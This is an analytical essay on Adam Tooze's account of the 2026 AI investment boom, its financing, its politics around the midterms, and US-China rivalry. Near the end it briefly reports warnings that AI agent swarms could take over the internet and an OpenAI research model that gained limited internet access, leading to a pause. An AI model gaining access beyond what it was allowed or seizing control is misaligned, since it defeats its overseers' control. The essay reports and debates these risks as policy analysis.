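- **Borrowing.** The big technology companies used to pay for investment out of their profits, but Aldasoro and colleagues found that their spending had outgrown the cash they had left over. Investment funds that lend directly to companies had more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related firms, up from almost nothing. In the bond market, the asset manager Apollo expects hyperscalers to be half of the ten largest investment-grade borrowers by 2030, according to a Financial Times report that Tooze quoted in *AI in the bond market*. Banks and telecom companies used to dominate that list, so cautious bond investors had little exposure to a fall in technology shares.
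- **Imports.** In May 2026, Tooze's *Top Links 1096 America's AI import boom* carried the news that the American trade deficit was widening despite record tariffs, largely because of AI investment. Much of the equipment comes from abroad. Trump's favourite boom was therefore working against his trade policy.
- **Inflation.** Builders of data centres compete with everyone else for equipment, workers and energy. The day before the midterm elections, Tooze's *Top Links 1273 AI price shock* led with "serious inflationary pressures" from the build-out. The Marxist economist Michael Roberts (2026), in *US mid-terms*, gives American inflation as 3.5%, against 2.7% a year earlier, but he stresses war and energy. Crude oil had risen by 57% in a year.
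- **Power.** Electricity bills had become a political problem by November 2026. Gioino (2026), in *Voters want relief from rising power bills*, describes Democrats as looking for a way to lower them without stalling the investment that was helping to drive the economy.

In 2025, Tooze foresaw the conflict over power, but he treated it mainly as a cost to the companies and did not consider what would happen if voters also had to pay.

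The danger of this borrowing is disputed. Aldasoro and colleagues found that funds charge AI companies almost the same interest as other borrowers, as if they were ordinary risks, while shareholders value them as if they will earn extraordinary profits. Either the lenders are underestimating the risk or the shareholders are overestimating the profits. But the bulletin rates the risk to financial stability as moderate, and loans to AI companies made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, also sees little evidence so far of weakness that would matter to the whole economy.

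Data centres may also be crowding out other building. Putzier and Lahart report that spending on data-centre construction in the first seven months of 2026 was about $9 billion higher than a year earlier, while spending on all other private construction was about $46 billion lower. The boom can't be the whole reason for that fall, because the fall is about five times the rise in data-centre spending, and Roberts notes that mortgage rates had passed 7%.

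### Monsters from different films

In *Alien v. Predator or MAGA meets AI*, a July 2026 essay for the 250th anniversary of the United States, Tooze (2026) returns to the word polycrisis, which he had doubted. He recalls using it for a world of "divergent, incongruent but overlapping shocks" and suggests that the occasion needs a more graphic image. He finds it in the "crossover", a kind of film that brings monsters from separate fictional worlds into one story. In *Batman: Dead End*, Batman has just cornered the Joker when a creature from the *Alien* films drags the Joker away. Then the hunters from the *Predator* films arrive, and the film ends with Batman surrounded.

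Tooze's monsters include China's huge growth, warlike "middle powers" such as Russia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, and an America caught up in MAGA and AI. The concept of polycrisis already allowed for shocks with separate origins. The monster image adds the intention that a shock like a pandemic lacks, because a Predator hunts, and so connects polycrisis to hyper-agency.

The image of monsters meeting in an alley also leaves out the main point of polycrisis in 2022, that shocks make each other worse. The monsters share only a location. "Alien v. Predator" is also an odd title for MAGA and AI because it suggests they are opponents, while Tooze had described them as allies ten months earlier.

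Tooze soon doubts that America is a single monster. He thinks China can play one character because its state pursues a recognisable national programme. American elites have lost that coherence, so he pictures the country as a "zone" or petri dish from which things emerge. In Chartbook in September 2025, he had called Trump the compression of America's "polycrisis in one country". Now he sees Trump as merely presiding over the zone and making a few billion dollars for himself, while the technology magnates seek hundreds of billions.

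Science students in Beijing asked Tooze how a technology as empowering as AI could also threaten their way of life. He first told them that AI's use of human creative work confirms Marx's picture of capitalism, in which people's own labour confronts them as an alien force. (This is close to Blakeley's idea of enclosure.) The students looked blank, so he compared AI to the atom bomb, another technology that people pressed ahead with although they could not calculate the consequences. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's scientific work, and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun worked for the state, while private companies and private money drive AI.

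Tooze grants that private firms helped to build the bomb and that public money helped to build Silicon Valley. But he thinks the difference between the two cases is huge and leaves open whose strategy AI serves. Neither Biden's administration nor Trump's had answered that question. The Pentagon stepped in when it feared that a new model might endanger national security, but Tooze saw no sign of anyone in Washington thinking seriously about the wider social effects.

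Much of the country had a stake in the boom. Tooze reports that the poorest fifth of Americans hold 15% of their small wealth in shares, double the proportion in 1998, and the richest 1% hold half or more. He also cites a BIS scenario in which labour's share of income falls to 20% over forty years. He calls it extreme but says investors are wagering trillions of dollars on it. That overstates the bet, since Microsoft shareholders can make money without so large a fall. But the danger he points to remains even if the fall is smaller, because many households would gain as shareholders from a change that would hurt them as workers.

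### Four outcomes and an election

Tooze ended *Malign coincidence* with a diagram of four possible futures, based on whether Trump's movement succeeds and whether AI delivers what its builders promised. He left the boxes empty but asked whether the alliance would last if both partners won, and what a Democratic comeback would look like "amidst the wreckage of a deflated AI boom". The other two outcomes, in which only one partner succeeds, can be inferred from what he says each gains from the alliance.

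| | AI delivers | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| **Trump's movement succeeds** | The partners may no longer need each other | Trump keeps power but loses the boom that kept business quiet |
| **Trump's movement fails** | Democrats face richer and more powerful companies | Democrats return to power in a slump |

Tooze thought the answers might begin to emerge "as soon as 2026", and named the midterm elections as one of the risks to Trump. On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026).

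In *After the midterms*, begun the morning after the vote, Tooze (2026) wrote that AI data centres had been "on this ballot" and had suffered a devastating reversal. He reported that Wall Street analysts were watching Texas, where 60 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and $200 billion of investment were at stake. A Democrat won the governorship there, but Republicans kept the legislature. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) reported that voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

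Those local votes are the best evidence of a revolt against the boom itself. The national result had many causes, and Tooze also lists tariffs, deportations, corruption, healthcare costs and the war with Iran. Roberts cites a Pew survey in which 84% of voters named the economy as their top priority. The election also leaves the political half of the diagram unsettled, because Trump remains president and Vance may still succeed him. Tooze treats the idea that MAGA is now a lame duck as an assumption.

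The economic half is even less clear. Share prices fell by some $3 trillion after the election, which Trump blamed on the Democrats' victory and MacCarthy and Klaus blame on overinvestment. They point out that AI shares were already falling in October, after the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Some of those data centres will keep earning after 2030, so not all of the gap is a loss. The fall was also uneven, and Tooze's "big beasts" fell relatively little. In *The beginning of the end of the AI bubble?*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) shows that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, lost 15.4% in the week of the election, while Alphabet gained 2.1%.

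MacCarthy and Klaus also took it as a bad sign that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, had lowered its target valuation for its public share offering from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. But even the lower range was above the $1 trillion that Blakeley says the company was seeking in August, so the cut is weak evidence that investors had given up on AI. The economist Dario Perkins, whom Tooze quoted in *Top Links 1267 Cracks in the AI boom*, had already acknowledged in October that revenues were rising fast and demand for computing was enormous. "AI delivers" can mean that the technology works or that the investment pays, and Tooze's diagram does not distinguish the two.

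In the diagram, Tooze also treats the fates of Trump's movement and AI as separate questions, which would make sense if only coincidence had brought them together. But by November they were affecting each other. Anger at data centres and power bills helped the Democrats, whose victory then made investors worry about data centres. Tooze's older idea of interacting shocks describes this better than the diagram does.

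The Democrats may not turn on the industry. Tooze warns that the "speedball economy", his name for Trump's mixture of stimulants, has drawn in powerful interests across the country and deeply implicated the Democrats. Legum (2026), in *Will the new Congress stand up to Big Tech?*, reports that the industry's billionaires spent more than $800 million on the elections, largely to back Republicans. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, campaigned for a national moratorium on new data centres. But Legum also describes Democratic leaders' funding from Big Tech and political ties to it. If the hyperscalers allied with Trump only for convenience, they have good reason to hedge again, as they did before 2024.

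## How does Tooze treat the rivalry with China and the fear of an AI catastrophe?

Tooze's explanation of the AI boom is mostly about America, with China as one of the rivals the companies are racing. He had given China a larger part in an interview for the World Economic Forum (2025) at the "Summer Davos" in Tianjin in June 2025. Asked whether AI was comparable to the printing press or the internet, he placed it within the history of the internet, without which neither ChatGPT nor DeepSeek could exist. But he thought AI's politics were new, and called it a technology "born contested".

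### Born contested

He explained the phrase through the iPhone, which "was born into the happy world of globalisation". It combined Californian technology with Chinese production, and people everywhere used one or a similar phone. AI arrived after that world had begun to break up. By Tooze's account, the first Trump administration stepped up sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and Joe Biden widened them. A series of reports also led Washington to see AI as a matter of national security. Tooze singles out one by a commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

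Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes that commission as full of industry insiders. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. The phrase "born contested" makes the process sound more natural than it was, because people from the industry helped start the contest.

Tooze has said less about the chip controls. In Tianjin he described Biden's policy, known as "small yard, high fence", as a highly rational attempt to keep American dominance in a few key areas and leave other trade free. But he also said that China's leaders had waited for relations to return to normal after Trump's first term, only for the tariffs to stay and the technology sanctions to escalate. By 2024 they expected either more of the same from the Democrats or a second Trump presidency, for which they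 prepared an economic stimulus. In an earlier Chartbook essay, quoted in Spectre's *"Bidenomics" in the International Context*, he compared the two countries to boxers in an "open-ended sparring match" in which neither wants a knockout but each hits hard enough to force a reaction.

This explains why the controls bred mistrust, but not whether they hold back Chinese AI or do more good than harm. Those questions have become more pressing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes Washington's options as bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them strictly, and expects a policy somewhere in between. It treats recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, as central to the debate. If the first country to achieve it gained a lasting lead, a possibility Tooze's boxing analogy leaves out, even a short delay to the other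 might matter a great deal.

### Solar panels and the Five-Year Plan

When Tooze discusses Chinese technology at length, he is usually talking about clean energy. In *A staggering reversal of assumptions*, a May 2026 interview in Eurozine, he recalls scrolling through news of the American and Israeli attack on Iran while waiting for updates on China's new Five-Year Plan. He contrasts a war that those who started it could not explain with the "relentless rationalism" of the Chinese Communist Party.

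Tooze's main evidence is solar power. He says that Chinese factories can produce at least 1,200 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, about as much as most of the American electricity system, and that batteries are quickly becoming cheap enough to cover the hours without sun. Pakistan imported 17 gigawatts of solar panels in about 18 months, mostly because better-off households wanted to escape their energy problems, not because of a government programme. In 2023 he had cited cheap solar panels as a technical fix that could spare politicians a harder argument. Three years later he thought that they had also shifted power towards China, which makes them.

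He credits China's green industrial policy for this as well as the technology itself. "Politics and power are always shaping the technological path," he says. An American government could likewise choose to keep burning fossil fuels, although he thinks holding back the alternative would take a "massive intervention." He also openly acknowledges that relying on China means relying on a state that represses independent environmentalists. He compares the dilemma to the 1930s, when many on the left accepted an alliance with Stalin's Soviet Union against fascism.

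Tooze does not extend this argument to AI in the interview or suggest that Chinese planners would handle a dangerous AI system better than American companies. China's success with solar panels would be poor evidence that its planners could.

In Tianjin, Tooze had suggested that Americans might not so much misunderstand China as be unable to face the truth about it. China dominates world manufacturing under a confident Communist Party, which he said is an economic, cultural and political shock to people who believed the West had won the Cold War. He later made a similar complaint about historical analogies, which he thinks people use to avoid facing something new.

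### Why the AI race is not a Manhattan Project

The Trump White House has compared its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic version of his Financial Times column of 2 October, Tooze (2026) objects that the comparison makes the present look too respectable. He understands why it appeals to people who want AI to seem urgent and patriotic. In the usual story of the Manhattan Project, the best minds of a generation helped to defeat fascism, and a grave Oppenheimer bore the moral burden.

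Tooze first objects that the comparison understates the danger. The early bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, let alone humanity. Only the hydrogen bomb, in the 1950s, brought an existential risk, one that could kill humanity or permanently ruin its future. Silicon Valley now discusses risks of that kind, so he thinks Stanley Kubrick's *Dr Strangelove* (1964) is a better guide than Los Alamos. In the film, rogue officers launch an attack that sets off a Soviet doomsday machine. Tooze points out that the officers were human, not software, and comparing the two doesn't reassure him.

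He finds the present even more absurd than the film because the leading figures, who used to be scientists, soldiers and officials, are now businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. The old rivalries between China and the United States, and between autocracy and democracy, remain.

Three weeks before Tooze's column, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk agreed with them (Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). Tooze writes that people immediately suspected the companies of spreading fear to win regulations that would protect their fragile monopoly. He imagines a headline about missile makers quarrelling with Wall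 Street over nuclear safety, and doubts that even Kubrick could have thought of it.

Tooze reports this suspicion without endorsing or rejecting it. Even if it is correct, the warnings could still be true, because a company can profit from a real danger. Companies have also profited from fear before. Tooze says that private contractors took much of the money in the nuclear arms race and worked hard to keep Washington alarmed. But they warned about the enemy's weapons, while Amodei is warning about a product that his own company makes.

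For Tooze, the most important difference between the Manhattan Project and AI is political economy, meaning who owns and pays for an activity, who profits from it, and what power that gives them. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, and it opened an era of government-funded science in large universities. AI came out of the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Tooze argues that when AI's makers could no longer cover the cost with their own cash and turned to Wall Street, they tied a possible threat to humanity to high finance. In the passage he reprinted in Chartbook, Tooze writes that the world has "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" in place of "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls".

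He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. That averages a little under $100 billion a year, or perhaps $200 billion in today's money. Abadi quoted a forecast for American AI investment in 2026 that was about three times the latter figure.

This account is in some tension with the one Tooze gave in Tianjin, where he described AI as emerging in a geopolitical contest. The column traces it to the advertising business. Both can be true if private companies developed the technology and governments then fought over it. An agreement between Washington and Beijing is the obvious remedy if rivalry between states drives the danger, but it would leave the cause in place if the companies' need for profit drives it. Tooze does not say whether rivalry or profit matters more.

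### Stories with a known ending

Rebecca Gibbons had also attacked the comparison a few days earlier, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Tooze is more interested in why people want such analogies. He argues in Chartbook that people are consoled by knowing how the earlier story ended, and all the more because nobody states the ending aloud. People who compare the present to the arms race know that the superpowers managed that race. Those who speak of a "middle-income trap", in which growing countries stall before they become rich, can assume that China will stall too and that the familiar order of nations will return.

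People leave out the worst parts to keep the stories comforting. They mention the Manhattan Project more readily than Hiroshima, and a new fascism more readily than the Holocaust. Tooze accepts that a hopeful story might rally people to a fight they could win, but he thinks the harm outweighs this benefit, because people then underestimate both the danger and how new their situation is.

His argument fits the White House's use of the Manhattan Project better than it fits people who compare AI to nuclear weapons to frighten their audience, since they have Hiroshima in mind. Tooze makes such comparisons himself. He had compared AI to the atom bomb for the students in Beijing that July, and he ends the column by mixing *Dr Strangelove* with two films about Wall Street greed.

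His practice is more defensible than his general complaint. In the Eurozine interview, Natasha Lennard asked whether the war on Iran was America's Suez, referring to the 1956 crisis in which Britain and France attacked Egypt and had to withdraw. Tooze found the difference more useful than the likeness. Britain and France had won militarily, but the United States, acting through the United Nations, humiliated them. No outside power can do that to America now. He compares AI with the atomic bomb in the same way, by asking what was present then and is missing now. His answer is that a state controlled the bomb.

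### Soros and the AI empires

Others have given AI a much larger place in the polycrisis than Tooze has. In 2023 the financier George Soros wrote for Project Syndicate that AI was its "main source", ahead of climate change and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. He credited Tooze with popularising the word, but he ranked the causes, which Tooze had tried to avoid doing. Soros hoped that concentrating on three of them would reduce the confusion, whereas Tooze regarded confusion as part of the experience. When the host in Tianjin asked Tooze what kept him awake at night, he named another pandemic and the climate. He did not mention AI, although he had just said that it might lead to a "truly transformative general intelligence".

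Niall Ferguson's view has changed more. In 2023 he dismissed talk of polycrisis as "just history", but in *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) he describes something close to a polycrisis with a single driver. He expects AI to help bring about the next 9/11, financial crisis, pandemic and perhaps world war.

In October 2026 Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, whose commission Tooze had singled out, published an essay in Foreign Affairs, much of which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). They describe America and China as AI empires. For decades programmers could copy software at almost no cost, they argue, but large AI models brought scarcity back because better ones need more chips, electricity, minerals and money. Only a few American and Chinese companies can afford the most advanced models, and everyone else depends on systems that they cannot inspect and that the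 owners could cut off. America has the best chips and models but an ageing grid, while China has plenty of power and strong manufacturing but lacks the most advanced chips.

Ferguson and his co-authors therefore think the outcome may depend on who can afford the race, rather than on who first builds a machine with general intelligence. Their precedent is HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, which made the rest of Britain's fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as it was introducing old-age pensions. They argue that a great power can have two of technological leadership, global commitments and generous welfare, but probably not all three.

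Like Tooze, they put money at the centre, but they ask whether the nation can pay, while he asks who profits and who decides. The economist Andrew Watt criticises them for confusing money with real resources. He argues that a state that borrows in its own currency can always pay its debts, though it may run short of workers or power stations. Tooze, who has often drawn on Keynes, has reason to agree. But the essay is a counterexample to Tooze's claim about consolation, because it uses the history of how empires usually end as a warning to both countries.

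They also note that China set out to lead in AI with a state plan in 2017, while American dominance came from private capital, light regulation and improvised export controls, a difference obscured by the phrase "AI race". Tooze's argument about private ownership therefore describes the American side of the race much better than the Chinese side.

### Does money remove the brakes?

On the day the column appeared, Esteban Actis posted a comparison on X that Tooze then used in Chartbook. Actis wrote that halting the atomic bomb project in 1942 would not have noticeably affected the US economy, whereas stopping the AI boom in 2026 would make it collapse, so nobody has any incentive to slow down. Tooze repeats only the milder half, that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

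That half is true, partly because the project was secret and investors could not have reacted to it. But the lack of shareholders did not make the bomb easy to stop. The American government went on to build the hydrogen bomb and kept spending for decades because it feared the Soviet Union. Finance can make a race harder to stop, but rivalry between states can keep one going without it.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers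 intend.

Actis was therefore wrong if he meant that no company would ever brake. OpenAI gave up time in a race that, by Tooze's account, companies measure in months. Yet it stopped for less than two weeks, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Actis said that ending the whole build-out would wreck the economy, which is very different from one company pausing briefly. The episode suggests that the financial cost of braking rises the longer it lasts and the more companies it involves. It is little evidence of what would happen if safety required a year-long halt.

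Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the offering at about $81 billion and the company's value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. The World Socialist Web Site's *Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) emphasises that the company warned of "existential" risks as it sold the shares, and concludes that the sale put a dangerous technology more firmly under the control of Wall Street and the American state.

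The sale is stronger evidence for Tooze's point about finance than anything he could cite in October. Investors heard the warning and bought anyway, and a long pause at Anthropic would now cost many of them money. This does not prove that they would prevent a pause. Shareholders can also lose everything in a disaster, so some might prefer a delay to an accident that ruined the company. That incentive is weaker for harm that falls mostly on other people, and it offers little protection against a catastrophe that would kill the shareholders too.

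Financial limits could also slow AI development. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and thinks that only financial and physical limits constrain them. If lenders lost confidence, the American build-out might slow without anyone deciding that it should. But it would slow because of disappointing profits, whether or not the models were safe, and China's build-out would not necessarily slow with it.

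Tooze takes the danger seriously but doesn't explain how an AI system might cause a catastrophe or whether engineers could prevent one. Neither the column nor the Chartbook essay discusses how to test a model, contain it or make it follow instructions. Ferguson reports that Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards, and governments to coordinate with authoritarian states where possible. Given his interest in power, Tooze could have asked who would appoint the evaluators and whether they could stop a release that investors were counting on. In the column, he discusses only suspicions about the companies' motives for calling for a slowdown.
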